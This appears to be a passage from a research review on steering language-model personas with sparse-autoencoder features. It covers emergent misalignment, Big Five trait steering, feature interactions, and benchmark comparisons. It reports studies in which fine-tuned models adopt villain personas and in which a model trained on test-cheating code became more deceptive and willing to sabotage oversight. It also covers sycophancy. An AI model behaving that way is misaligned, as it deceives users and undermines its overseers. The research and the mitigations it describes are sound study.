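Feature activity partly explains the differences between the fine-tuned models. Features 31 and 55 tended to become active after training on obviously wrong advice, while a feature for understatement (249) became active after training on subtly wrong advice. Feature 55 also causes absurd answers more readily than the other features do, and models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers. We would expect this pattern if each model's character were a different mixture of a few features. However, the comparison of feature 55 with absurd answers used only one model per dataset. A stronger test would be to steer the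 original model with the proposed mixture and see whether it reproduces the whole profile.

Another experiment separated the toxic persona from deception. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on code that cheats on its tests. The resulting model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but it was more deceptive and more willing to sabotage human oversight. One form of deception was answering confidently when a question required a tool the model didn't have. Steering with a deception feature made such answers more common, but steering with the toxic persona feature did not.

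### Features that fine-tuning suppresses

Ranking features by how much their activity increases misses any that fine-tuning weakens. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported on the 1,000 features whose activity fell the most. It labels them with negative numbers, starting with feature −1, whose activity fell the most.

Steering the misaligned copies with feature −1 brought misalignment below 1% in every copy, and less than 1% of answers were incoherent. Every other feature that reduced misalignment made the answers less coherent. Feature −1 is active on instructional and explanatory writing, and in chats it is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Steering toward it produced neutral, practical advice, while steering away from it produced whimsical, abstract answers. OpenAI therefore calls it the assistant persona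 feature. Many of the other features that reduced misalignment also relate to giving advice or answering questions, though one is active on sad news.

Adjusting the villain features can make a good model misaligned or a misaligned model better. Strengthening many of the top assistant features could restore good behaviour in a misaligned model, but suppressing them in the original model caused little misalignment. OpenAI concludes that villain features drive misalignment and assistant features protect against it.

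This supports the idea that a persona direction needs negative weights. Going from the Assistant to the villain strengthens the toxic persona and weakens the assistant persona, so a list of only the features that increased would omit the second change. OpenAI speculates that adopting any new persona involves suppressing the default one, which fits the Assistant Axis that Lu and colleagues found.

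The result for feature −1 is impressive, but returning a model to its default character is probably easier than giving it a new one. Chat training has already taught GPT-4o how the Assistant behaves in a wide range of situations, so changing one feature may be enough to restore all of that behavior.

### Choosing features by their effect

Steering with a feature and grading the answers takes too long to do for two million features. Selecting candidates by their change in activity is much faster, but it could miss the most important ones. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, tried estimating each feature's effect directly. They gave feature $i$ this score at each token of a prompt:

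$$\delta_i = -(g \cdot d_i)\,\big((a - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $a$ is the activation and $\bar{a}$ is the average activation over many prompts. The gradient $g$ measures how a small change in the activation would affect the loss on a particular answer. The first factor, with its minus sign, therefore measures how much a small push along the feature's direction would make the answer more likely. The second measures how much further than usual the activation lies in that direction.

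This addresses the problem in the pirate example, where feature M made the model write like a pirate and feature R only responded to the pirate words. R is much more active than usual, but its score is zero because pushing along its direction changes nothing.

To apply the method to emergent misalignment, they collected 35 pairs of answers from one misaligned model, each with a malicious and a harmless answer to the same prompt. For each feature, they averaged the scores over each prompt's tokens, subtracted the harmless answer's score from the malicious one's, and averaged the differences over the pairs. The top 100 features by this measure included more that could control misalignment than the top 100 by change in activity, and their average effect was larger. The same was true for a second behaviour, in which a model endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

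The same feature ranked first for both misalignment and inappropriate endorsement. It responds to emotionally charged political argument, and steering with it makes the model provocative and aggressive. It also had the strongest steering effect, increasing misalignment by 53% and inappropriate endorsement by 40%.

If one feature can produce either a villain who wants to rule the world or a companion who encourages a user's bad ideas, that feature alone doesn't determine which character appears. The rest presumably comes from the prompt, as it did when Lu and colleagues steered along the Assistant Axis. A high score for a single feature may therefore overstate how much of the persona the feature contains.

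### Replications in open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the approach on four open-weight models. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or computer security, and compared it with a copy trained on good answers in the same field, which should cancel out changes that came only from the topic. They chose about 30 features per model from those that increased the most, selecting ones whose descriptions, such as sarcasm or manipulation, suggested a link with misalignment.

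They steered well-behaved models with each feature, again allowing at most 10% of answers to be incoherent. For each setting, they graded 30 answers to each of eight questions.

| Model | Features tested | Features that caused misalignment | Misaligned answers with the best feature | Misaligned answers after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% | 25–35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% | 17–28% |
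| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% | 23–27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% | 21–27% |

The 62% came from a Gemma 3 feature that activates on prompts asking for an uncensored or evil assistant, much like GPT-4o's toxic persona feature. Steering with it made the model call itself a harmful assistant and propose cruel plans, though the model sometimes added that the plans were hypothetical. In both Gemma models, steering with a single feature caused more misalignment than fine-tuning did.

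Disturbing the model does not by itself explain these effects. Vetter and colleagues also steered the three smaller models with 50 features each, picked at random from those that had increased most. A random feature's highest misalignment rate averaged 0.2% or less, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the features they had chosen. As with GPT-4o, the size of a feature's increase did not predict its effect.

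An earlier replication on the same Llama and Qwen models found features for villains, manipulation and sadism. It found three of the four Llama features in the table, even though the two teams selected features differently. Switching off ten features at a single layer substantially reduced misalignment in both models but did not eliminate it. Surprisingly, many of these features also became stronger, though less so, in copies of the models trained on good medical advice.

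Gemma 2's three strongest features had similar misalignment rates, between 31% and 36%, but produced quite different characters. Given the same prompt, one character wanted the whole world to worship it, another laid down moral rules about gender, and the third tried to rally people to a cause. The misalignment rate doesn't distinguish between these characters because it only measures how often a model behaves like some kind of villain.

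### Causing a persona and explaining it

Vetter and colleagues suppressed individual features in the misaligned copies of Gemma 3 to test whether a misaligned model depends on the same features that can create a villain. The last three columns show the percentage of misaligned answers that remained.

| Feature suppressed | Misalignment it causes in a good model | Medical | Legal | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
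| None | – | 35% | 25% | 27% |
| Harmful jailbreak persona | 62% | 5% | 16% | 6% |
| Jailbreak prompt detector | 12% | 22% | 23% | 14% |
| AI colonisation briefing | 4% | 4% | 9% | 7% |

The colonisation feature, which responds to science fiction about AI and dystopias, caused hardly any misalignment. But suppressing it reduced misalignment about as well as suppressing the jailbreak persona in two fields, and better in the third. A feature's ability to produce a misaligned persona therefore doesn't reliably predict how much a particular misaligned persona depends on it.

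Researchers can also block features during fine-tuning and see whether the persona still develops. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) chose 20 features in Llama 3.1 8B that could each cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned one. They fine-tuned the model on bad advice and penalised it whenever one of these features moved further in the harmful direction than it did in the original model. Across six fields, this reduced emergent misalignment by 93%, while the model still learned to give the bad advice it was trained on. Penalising random features had little or no effect.

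With longer training, the misalignment gradually returned, even when the researchers froze all the layers after the one with the blocked features. They searched that layer again and found more features that could control misalignment. Blocking both sets kept misalignment lower. The model therefore learned the villain persona most easily through the original 20 features, but could also learn it through others.

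Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, removed a small set of directions without using an SAE. Nadaf ran Qwen 2.5 14B on identical answers after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. The difference in activations gave four directions for each of four fields, and the directions for different fields overlapped heavily. Removing them throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model caused misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

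Nadaf reports that removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in its training data. The control looks better than it did with the 20 features, but the model may have avoided becoming a villain simply because it never learned to give the bad advice. This is less of a concern with the BLOCK-EM result.

### Why a villain may be an easy case

These experiments are the clearest evidence so far for sparse control. Picking out one feature from 2.1 million takes only about 21 bits, and that one feature changes GPT-4o's answers to questions about wishes, religion and history. The large effects are unlikely to be luck, even though the teams chose steering strengths using the same questions they reported results on. With 240 answers, a misalignment rate of 62% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The true uncertainty is larger because there were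 only eight different questions, but it is not large enough to explain the gap between 62% and almost zero. I am more cautious about features that caused misalignment in only 4% or 5% of answers.

Fine-tuning changed between 7% and 27% of all features at least slightly in the four open models, so the experiments do not show that the whole change in activations is sparse. Even 7% of the smallest dictionary is about 9,000 features, though a small fraction of them accounted for most of the change. It may therefore be possible to control a persona with a few features even if its direction in activation space is not sparse.

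Emergent misalignment is also unusually easy to study. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* acknowledges that the researchers already knew what behaviour to look for, had prompts that brought it out, and could detect it with a grader model. The fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so the new persona was likely to be one of the most obvious changes inside the model. It would be much harder to grade whether a model had taken on the persona of a tired schoolteacher.

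Villains are also stock characters throughout models' training text. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated their misalignment features, and found many about fictional villains and domination. Fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on these documents made models coherently misaligned in up to about 11% of answers, but fine-tuning on the human-written documents themselves did not. One explanation they offer is that fine-tuning attaches a character the model has already learned to the assistant role.

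It also takes very little training to bring out the character. Reinforcement learning that only rewards a model for bad answers can produce it, and so can the smallest possible (rank-1) change to a single weight matrix. If the theory of Peng and colleagues applies to chat models, such a common character should have its own feature even in a fairly small dictionary.

The villain would then have its own dictionary feature, as the pirate does, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether a few features could combine to produce a character that lacks one. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning a model on an unusual schoolteacher's answers about chemistry, finding the features that changed, and checking whether a few of them also reproduce the way she talks to her colleagues.

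## Experiments that combine several features or traits

Researchers would have to combine several features or traits to produce a character without its own feature, such as the tired schoolteacher. Recent work on combining them mostly uses the Big Five, a standard set of personality dimensions in psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

### One feature per trait

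In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) looked for individual features that control each trait in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the output of a larger DeepSeek model. They had a language model write 500 pairs of sentences per trait. Each pair describes two reactions to the same situation, such as a deadline at work, one from someone who scores high on the trait and one from someone who scores low. A feature became a candidate if it was active in many more sentences of one kind than of the other.

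The researchers then steered the model with the candidates. Three psychologists checked 723 of them and agreed that only 138 (19%) changed the model's answers in a way that fitted the trait. One feature in layer 23 was active on 88% of the conscientious reactions and 10% of the careless ones, yet steering with it in either direction barely changed what the model wrote. A language model that judged the same 723 candidates accepted 286, but only 103 of these were among the psychologists' 138.

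Zhang and colleagues picked one working feature per trait and steered with it at five times its maximum strength, in both directions. They measured the effect with TRAIT, a multiple-choice personality test for language models. The table shows how often the model chose an answer typical of someone high in the trait.

| Trait | Feature suppressed | No steering | Feature strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
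| Neuroticism | 10% | 21% | 44% |
| Extraversion | 40% | 45% | 66% |
| Agreeableness | 63% | 71% | 78% |
| Conscientiousness | 83% | 87% | 90% |
| Openness | 52% | 52% | 54% |

The model's answers stayed mostly coherent, with at least 94% still valid. Difference-in-means vectors at the same layers gave mixed results. The neuroticism vector left the model unable to answer most questions, possibly because the researchers used the same steering strength for every trait. But the agreeableness and openness vectors worked better than the SAE features and caused little damage. The openness vector moved the score between 35% and 61%, so the layer contains a usable direction for openness that the single SAE feature mostly fails to capture.

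### Sets of features for one trait

In *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions*, Courtis and Hu (2026) steered the same model with sets of features. They generated 12,000 social media posts that expressed the Big Five traits to different degrees. For each trait, they averaged the model's activations over the high-scoring posts and over the low-scoring posts. They then passed both averages through an SAE with 32,768 features and ranked the features by how much their strengths differed between the two.

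The steering vector strengthened the top features from one end of this ranking and suppressed the top features from the other, weighting each feature in proportion to the difference in its strength. Courtis and Hu had to choose how many features to strengthen, how many to suppress, and how strongly to adjust each group. They tried 625 combinations of these four numbers for each trait and refined the best one. They scored each combination by how closely the steered text resembled examples of the trait, minus a penalty for lower accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

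The best setting for extraversion used only 13 features, 9 strengthened and 4 suppressed. Conscientiousness used 39, more than half of them suppressed. Openness had 25 strengthened features, the most the initial search allowed, so more might have worked better. These counts are not minimums, because the score did not penalize extra features.

To test the result, language models and people read pairs of texts, one steered and one not, and chose the one that showed more of the trait. A trial consisted of 20 such choices and counted as a success if more than 80% were right.

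| Trait | Successful trials, language models | Successful trials, people |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 94% | 98% |
| Neuroticism | 92% | 95% |
| Agreeableness | 78% | 58% |
| Extraversion | 74% | 65% |
| Openness | 50% | 30% |

These results are good for most traits, since random guessing would succeed in only about 0.1% of trials. When steered towards conscientiousness, the model wrote a diary entry that compared working on spreadsheets to therapy. When steered away from it, the model wrote about a diarist who stayed up until 2 a.m. scrolling through social media.

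Openness was the weakest trait even with many features, and it was also the weakest for Zhang and colleagues. Courtis and Hu suggest that language models may already be so open that a further increase is hard to notice. For conscientiousness, the set of features seems to have worked much better than the single feature, which moved the questionnaire score by only 7 percentage points in total. But the two results aren't directly comparable, because a judge comparing two diary entries can detect differences that a multiple-choice test misses.

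Steering too strongly damaged the text. As Courtis and Hu raised the strength of the neuroticism features from 0 to 30, the diarist went from reflective to worried about bills. The sentences became choppy at 20, and at 30 the text broke into fragments about an assistant and its thoughts. The best strengths for the five traits were between about 13 and 20, fairly close to the strength at which the text became incoherent.

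This is decent evidence that a few dozen features can control a trait, but Courtis and Hu steered only one trait at a time. They expect changing one trait to affect others, and recommend measuring all five traits together before trying to steer several.

### Twenty features as a target for prompts

A sparse set of features can also guide the search for a prompt. Saini, Tang and Liu (2026) compared two ways of doing this in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*. They aimed to reduce three unwanted behaviours, which they call personas: agreeing with the user's opinion (sycophancy), giving false answers (hallucination) and preferring short-term rewards (myopic reward).

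RESGA and SAEGA both search for an eight-token prompt that moves the model's activation away from the unwanted behaviour, and they differ only in how they define that direction. RESGA uses the full difference-in-means vector, while SAEGA uses the 20 SAE features whose average strength differs most between examples with and without the behaviour. An evolutionary search keeps 100 candidate prompts and uses gradients to guide token replacements over 1,000 rounds. It also favours prompts to which the model assigns high probability.

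Saini and colleagues tested the prompts on questions with two possible answers and counted how often the model preferred the bad one. These are averages over a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model:

| Behaviour | No prompt | Prompt for a random direction | RESGA (full vector) | SAEGA (20 features) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 80% | 80% | 54% | 57% |
| Hallucination | 51% | 69% | 46% | 46% |
| Myopic reward | 56% | 53% | 37% | 37% |

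A sycophancy rate of 50% is ideal because the model then neither favours nor opposes the user's view. Both methods reached about 50% in Llama and Qwen, but Gemma remained at 63% with RESGA and 71% with SAEGA.

Twenty features were therefore about as good a target as the full vector. The prompts for random directions mostly didn't help, so the choice of direction matters. The prompts also had little effect on how well the models predicted ordinary text. Qwen's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 10.9 to 12.5, while Llama's and Gemma's fell slightly.

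However, many of the prompts are gibberish, and some exploit the test's format. The sycophantic answer was often option A, and some prompts, mainly from RESGA, contained the letter B, which made the model more likely to answer B. SAEGA's prompts more often raised the probability of words such as "However" and "But", which looks more like a real change in behaviour.

SAEGA also uses the 20 features differently from steering. It adds up the encoder directions that detect features, whereas steering adds the decoder directions that write them. The prompt that the search finds can change thousands of features. The result suggests that 20 features are enough to recognise sycophancy and measure progress against it, but it doesn't show that changing those 20 directly would have the same effect.

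### Adding trait vectors

None of these studies combines traits, which any realistic character would require. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combine them using ordinary difference-in-means vectors. They made ten vectors, one for each end of each Big Five dimension, such as outgoing and solitary for extraversion. To make each vector, they compared Qwen2.5 7B's answers under system prompts that called for the trait with its answers under prompts that suppressed it.

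Vectors for opposite ends of a dimension point in strongly opposing directions. Most other pairs are close to perpendicular, though some overlap. For example, the vectors for nervous and careless are positively correlated, perhaps because text about anxious people often describes them as distracted.

To test combinations, the researchers turned a 44-item personality questionnaire into scenarios and had another model score the answers. Adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors together produced high scores for both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one kept extraversion high but reduced agreeableness.

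They then let the steering weights vary with the situation during a conversation instead of keeping them fixed. Before each reply, the model uses its character description and the user's message to predict a weight between −2 and 2 for each dimension. The system ignores weights of 0.5 or less in magnitude and adds up the rest.

In one of the 800 test scenarios, Marcus, who runs a food truck, gets an invitation to join a local association while he is overwhelmed with customers. The unsteered model wrote a polite, orderly reply, while the steered model wrote a rambling one in which Marcus was interested but kept returning to his broken generator and the health inspector. A language model judged the steered replies better than the unsteered ones in 73% to 91% of comparisons, depending on which model was steered. Steering changed MMLU scores by no more than one percentage point.

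This is a sparse combination in a sense, because each reply uses at most a few weights. But the dictionary consists of ten traits that the researchers chose and labelled in advance, and each trait's vector is dense and might need hundreds of SAE features to describe. PERSONA therefore supports the claim that adding trait vectors can make a model express several traits at once, but it does not show whether each trait is itself a sparse combination of SAE features.

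It also doesn't build whole characters from traits. The unsteered reply already named Marcus's food truck business, so his identity came from the written profile, and the ten personality vectors adjusted his mood and manner. The main comparison with fine-tuning, an average score of 9.60 against 9.61, also covers one trait at a time.

### When effects do not add up

High scores for two traits at once show that neither vector cancelled the other, but their effects may still not have simply added up. The interaction between two pushes measures the difference. Let $x$ be an activation, $a$ and $b$ two steering vectors, and $f$ some measure of the output, such as a sarcasm score. The interaction is

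$$I = f(x+a+b) - f(x+a) - f(x+b) + f(x)$$

$I$ is zero if the effects add up, positive if the two vectors together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, and negative if they have a smaller one. The vectors add linearly in the residual stream, so any interaction comes from the nonlinear layers that follow.

Take a single unit that outputs $\max(0, x-1)$, meaning it does nothing until its input exceeds 1. Suppose its input starts at 0 and each vector adds 0.8. Neither is enough alone, so both separate effects are zero. Together they bring the input to 1.6 and the output to 0.6:

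$$I = 0.6 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 0.6$$

If the unit makes the model contemptuous, a tiredness vector and a sarcasm vector could each pass a safety test alone but produce a contemptuous schoolteacher persona when combined.

The interaction also depends on the starting point. If the input starts at 2, the output is 1 with no push, 1.8 with either push alone and 2.6 with both, so the interaction is 2.6 − 1.8 − 1.8 + 1 = 0. The same two vectors could therefore combine predictably in one context, such as a chemistry lesson, but not in another, such as an argument with a colleague.

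We can apply the formula to Feng and colleagues' results by treating one vector at double strength as two equal vectors added together. A language model scored from 0 to 100 how strongly each answer expressed the trait.

| Vector | No steering | One dose | Two doses | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solitary | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 | +0.3 |
| Nervous | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 | +18.6 |
| Outgoing | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 | −26.9 |
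| Careless | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 | −68.6 |

Only the solitary vector is close to additive. The second dose of nervousness had a larger effect than the first, as in the threshold example. The large negative values for outgoing and careless partly reflect the scale, since a score of 83.8 can rise by only 16.2. Feng and colleagues report a strong linear relationship between dose and questionnaire score for most traits, but a curved relationship can also produce a high linear correlation.

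Interactions are a bigger problem for SAE features than for ten trait vectors because there are more pairs. The 13 features for extraversion form 78 pairs, and the 39 for conscientiousness form 741. Testing each feature separately, as most studies do, can't reveal any of these interactions. Weaker steering should help, because if the output changes smoothly, halving the steering strength of both features in a pair halves their separate effects but cuts their interaction to about a quarter.

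### Features that are harmless alone

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (May 2026) found in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that features did much more damage together than separately. They argue that researchers usually test a feature only alone and at one typical strength. They instead tested features alone and together, at several strengths, and compared them with random directions, a design they call a steering grid.

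Their main example uses three features in Qwen3 1.7B that are active when the model answers introspective questions. The features relate to philosophy of mind, disclaimers about being an AI, and wonder. When the researchers suppressed any one of them, the model could still write a soup recipe or explain how to change a tyre. When they suppressed all three at the same strength, some answers had the layout of a recipe or set of instructions but were filled with invented codes. One recipe was titled "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY" and called for "Vc. 100+" of tomato.

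The three directions are nearly perpendicular, so suppressing all of them moves the activation almost twice as far as suppressing one. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore also tested other interventions that moved the activations a similar distance.

| Change to the model | Answers with invented codes |
|---|---|
| All three features suppressed | 7 of 72 (9.7%) |
| Philosophy feature alone, suppressed twice as hard | 1 of 90 (1.1%) |
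| Five other sets of three features suppressed | 0 of 360 |
| 50 random directions | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) |

This suggests that the specific combination matters as well as the size of the push. But the other sets of features caused ordinary kinds of breakdown, such as repeating a word over and over, in 8% to 54% of answers, compared with 4% for the original three.

The evidence from other models is mixed. In Gemma 2 2B, strengthening three features together garbled 58% of answers to everyday tasks, while strengthening one of them at the same setting garbled none. In Llama 3.1 8B, suppressing three features garbled 21% of answers, while suppressing one garbled none. But suppressing the single feature strongly enough to match the total size of the three-feature change garbled 12.5% and made the text just as repetitive as suppressing all three did. Changes of that size in random directions did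 not cause this damage. So in Llama, much of the apparent interaction between features came from the larger total change.

The same caution applies to strengthening features. When the researchers strengthened the three Qwen features together, philosophical vocabulary appeared in 89% of answers to everyday tasks, compared with none when they strengthened only the philosophy feature at the same setting. At double strength, the philosophy feature alone produced such vocabulary in 56% of answers. Researchers who add five features at fixed strengths and get a stronger persona should check whether one feature at a higher strength would do the same.

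These pushes were very strong. The combined push on Qwen was longer than the model's typical activation during text generation, whereas OpenAI's experiments on GPT-4o used pushes of at most three quarters of that length. A persona made by adjusting several features slightly might avoid this kind of damage.

Common coherence checks can also miss repetitive output. Automated detectors often look for very short answers or a single word repeated many times. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found settings where the model recycled whole phrases and its vocabulary was only about a third as varied as usual, yet such a detector reported no problems. A low failure rate on a questionnaire, like the one Zhang and colleagues report, is similarly limited because it shows that the model can still pick an option without testing whether it can stay interesting for a whole conversation.

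### Labels that do not predict effects

The label of a dictionary feature can be a poor guide to what steering with it does, because labels usually come from the text on which the feature is active. A researcher who builds a schoolteacher persona from features labeled "teaching", "fatigue" and "patience" may therefore not get the intended behavior.

Steering the disclaimer feature in Qwen and Gemma had effects that the feature's label doesn't suggest. Without steering, Qwen gave a disclaimer about being an AI in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Strengthening the feature should have kept that rate high, but the rate fell to 34%, and the model began to write like a contemplative philosopher. Most of those answers were repetitive, and only 12 of 96 were fully intact. The result in Gemma was cleaner, with almost no loss of variety in the vocabulary. Suppressing the feature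 reduced disclaimers from 97% to 61% of answers, but it also made the model speak as "we" in every answer, up from 6% before steering.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes a similar gap in a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers steered with 29 features related to social bias and politics, one at a time. Between steering factors of −5 and 5, the model's general knowledge held up well for all 29 features, and outside that range it dropped sharply. But even within the safe range, there were side effects:

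- Strengthening a feature for awareness of gender bias increased gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%.
- A feature for anti-abortion views had a larger effect on answers about immigration (22%) than a feature for immigration itself (4%).
- Features for neutrality and for multiple perspectives reduced bias in all nine categories tested, which was a useful side effect.

The features in Zhang and colleagues' study had side effects too. When the steered models were tested on problems that require social skills, strengthening the extraversion feature raised the score for expressive skill from 45% to 52%, but lowered attention to detail from 50% to 41% and goal regulation from 39% to 29%. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign that the features are meaningful, because psychologists have found similar trade-offs in people. That is plausible, although some of the skills appear to be tested with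 only a few dozen questions. The trade-off would still be a problem for anyone who wanted a persona that is both outgoing and attentive to detail.

According to *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, steering against stereotypes worked as intended in pretrained models, but in fine-tuned models it mostly suppressed unrelated outputs. Overall scores did not reveal this. *SteeringSafety* (2025) uses the word "entanglement" for such unintended effects, where changing one safety behaviour alters others.

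### Correcting for side effects

Side effects and interactions are different problems. If side effects add up, a researcher can measure them and correct for them. Suppose a warmth feature raises a model's warmth by 10 points and lowers its strictness by 4, while a strictness feature raises strictness by 10 and lowers warmth by 6. Using both at normal strength gives a teacher with only 4 more points of warmth and 6 more of strictness. To get 10 of each, the researcher needs weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ such that

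$$10w_1 - 6w_2 = 10, \qquad -4w_1 + 10w_2 = 10$$

The solution is $w_1 \approx 2.1$ and $w_2 \approx 1.8$. The correction works in theory but roughly doubles both pushes. Courtis and Hu's best settings were already close to the point where text becomes incoherent, so a character with conflicting traits may be impossible to produce even if each trait is easy to produce alone.

Another option is to drop the requirement that the steering vector itself be sparse. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) measures how a steering vector changes which SAE features are active afterwards, then finds a vector that changes a chosen feature with as few side effects as possible. On a range of tasks, this gave a better balance between effect and coherence than difference-in-means vectors or the feature's own direction. For a persona, the list of desired feature changes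 could then be short and readable even if the vector that causes them is dense.

Measuring the vectors one at a time can't show how they will interact. Someone building the schoolteacher persona from these vectors would have to test the finished combination in both the classroom and the staffroom, because their effects can add up in one setting and interact in another.

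## Comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning

Most people who want a chatbot to play a character write a prompt, and developers who want a lasting change fine-tune the model. Neither method requires knowing the model's features, so both are useful baselines for steering. If one paragraph of instructions produces a better schoolteacher than any small set of features, the features fail to capture something in the model. Very small fine-tunes also show how little of the model has to change to produce a new character.

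### Steering against prompts on AxBench

The benchmark *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) tests all of these methods on the same task. The researchers steered two of Google's chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, at two layers each. For each layer, they picked 500 concepts from a public list of SAE feature labels, so every concept came with a feature that should represent it. GPT-4o mini wrote 72 answers containing each concept as training data for the methods that need it.

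Each method then had to bring the concept into the model's answers to ten unrelated instructions. GPT-4o mini gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and reading fluently ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$s = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer with two 2s and a 1 gets 1.5, but a 0 for any of the three makes the overall score 0. More mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge therefore can't make up for broken sentences in a steered model's answer. For the steering methods, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths per concept, chose the one that scored best on five of the instructions and reported its score on the other five.

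| Method | What it does | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds instructions that another model wrote | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Learns a low-rank edit to the activations | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Learns a low-rank change to the weights | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Adds one trained vector | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Adds one averaged vector | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
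| SAE feature | Adds one feature's direction | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |

The SAE features did much worse than prompting, averaging 0.165 compared with about 0.9. A method would get those averages if 11% and 60% of its answers, respectively, scored 1.5 and the rest scored 0.

Prompting also improved a lot on the larger model, while the vectors did not. Both Gemma models are small by current standards, so the gap could be even wider in a frontier model. But the prompts had an advantage, because they were detailed instructions to mention the concept even where it didn't fit, and chat models are trained extensively to follow instructions.

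### The best direction may not be in the dictionary

The last three methods in the table all steer by adding a unit vector multiplied by a strength, so their scores differ mainly because they add different vectors. ReFT-r1 trains its vector both to make the example answers more likely and to detect the concept. It scored more than three times as high as the SAE features. So for many concepts a single direction steers fairly well, but it isn't the direction of the feature with the matching label. A weighted sum of several features might come closer to that direction, but AxBench uses only one feature per concept.

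Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects a concept in text. The detection score below is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
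| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The probe and ReFT-r1 detect concepts almost equally well, but ReFT-r1 is more than five times as good at steering. Replacing the labelled SAE feature with one that detects the concept far better made steering slightly worse. These results, measured on hundreds of concepts, show the gap between observation and control that Guo and colleagues describe.

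ReFT-r1 may also be an alternative to SAEs. Wu and colleagues trained a ReFT-r1 vector for each of about 16,000 concept labels, and the training data cost less than a cent per concept. A persona could then be a sum of a few trait vectors. But someone has to list the traits in advance, whereas an SAE can find features that nobody thought to look for.

### Choosing features by their effect on the output

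According to Arad and colleagues, SAE features scored badly on AxBench partly because the benchmark used the wrong ones. They give each feature an output score. First they project the feature's direction onto the model's vocabulary to get the 20 tokens it should promote most. Then they strongly amplify the feature while the model processes the neutral phrase "In my experience," and measure how much more likely the best-ranked of those tokens becomes. Computing the score takes one model run per feature and no examples of the concept.

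One study reran the AxBench test on Gemma 2 9B, first with all features, then with only those that had a high output score.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, rerun, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

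Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement, which brings SAE features close to the trained methods, but much of that gain came from rerunning the same method. At layer 31, the score rose from 0.140 to 0.387 in the rerun before they removed any features, and filtering added only another 21%. At layer 20, filtering added 86%. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain the rerun's higher score. If a rerun can change a method's score this much, small differences between methods on AxBench probably don't mean much.

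The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose feature failed. In a separate test on randomly chosen features, even a much lower threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of them. The filtered averages show that some SAE features steer well, but the features needed for a particular persona, such as a tired schoolteacher, may be among those removed.

Selecting features by output score may discard ones that are useful for personas. The score is high when a feature promotes a particular set of words, which suits a topic such as hair better than a trait such as patience. In Gemma, features with high output scores were mostly in the last third of the layers, and features in the middle layers tended to score low. Yet the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o came from a middle layer. Dupre la Tour and Mossing's attribution method estimates a feature's effect on whole answers, so it looks better suited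 to finding such features.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested the common practice of ranking features by how closely their activity follows a behaviour and steering with the top few. Across several tasks, this was not the best choice. Features with directions similar to that of a probe for the behaviour steered about as well as the top-ranked ones, possibly because of feature splitting. A short list of the top features could therefore leave out useful parts of the same trait.

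### Better labels and easier concepts

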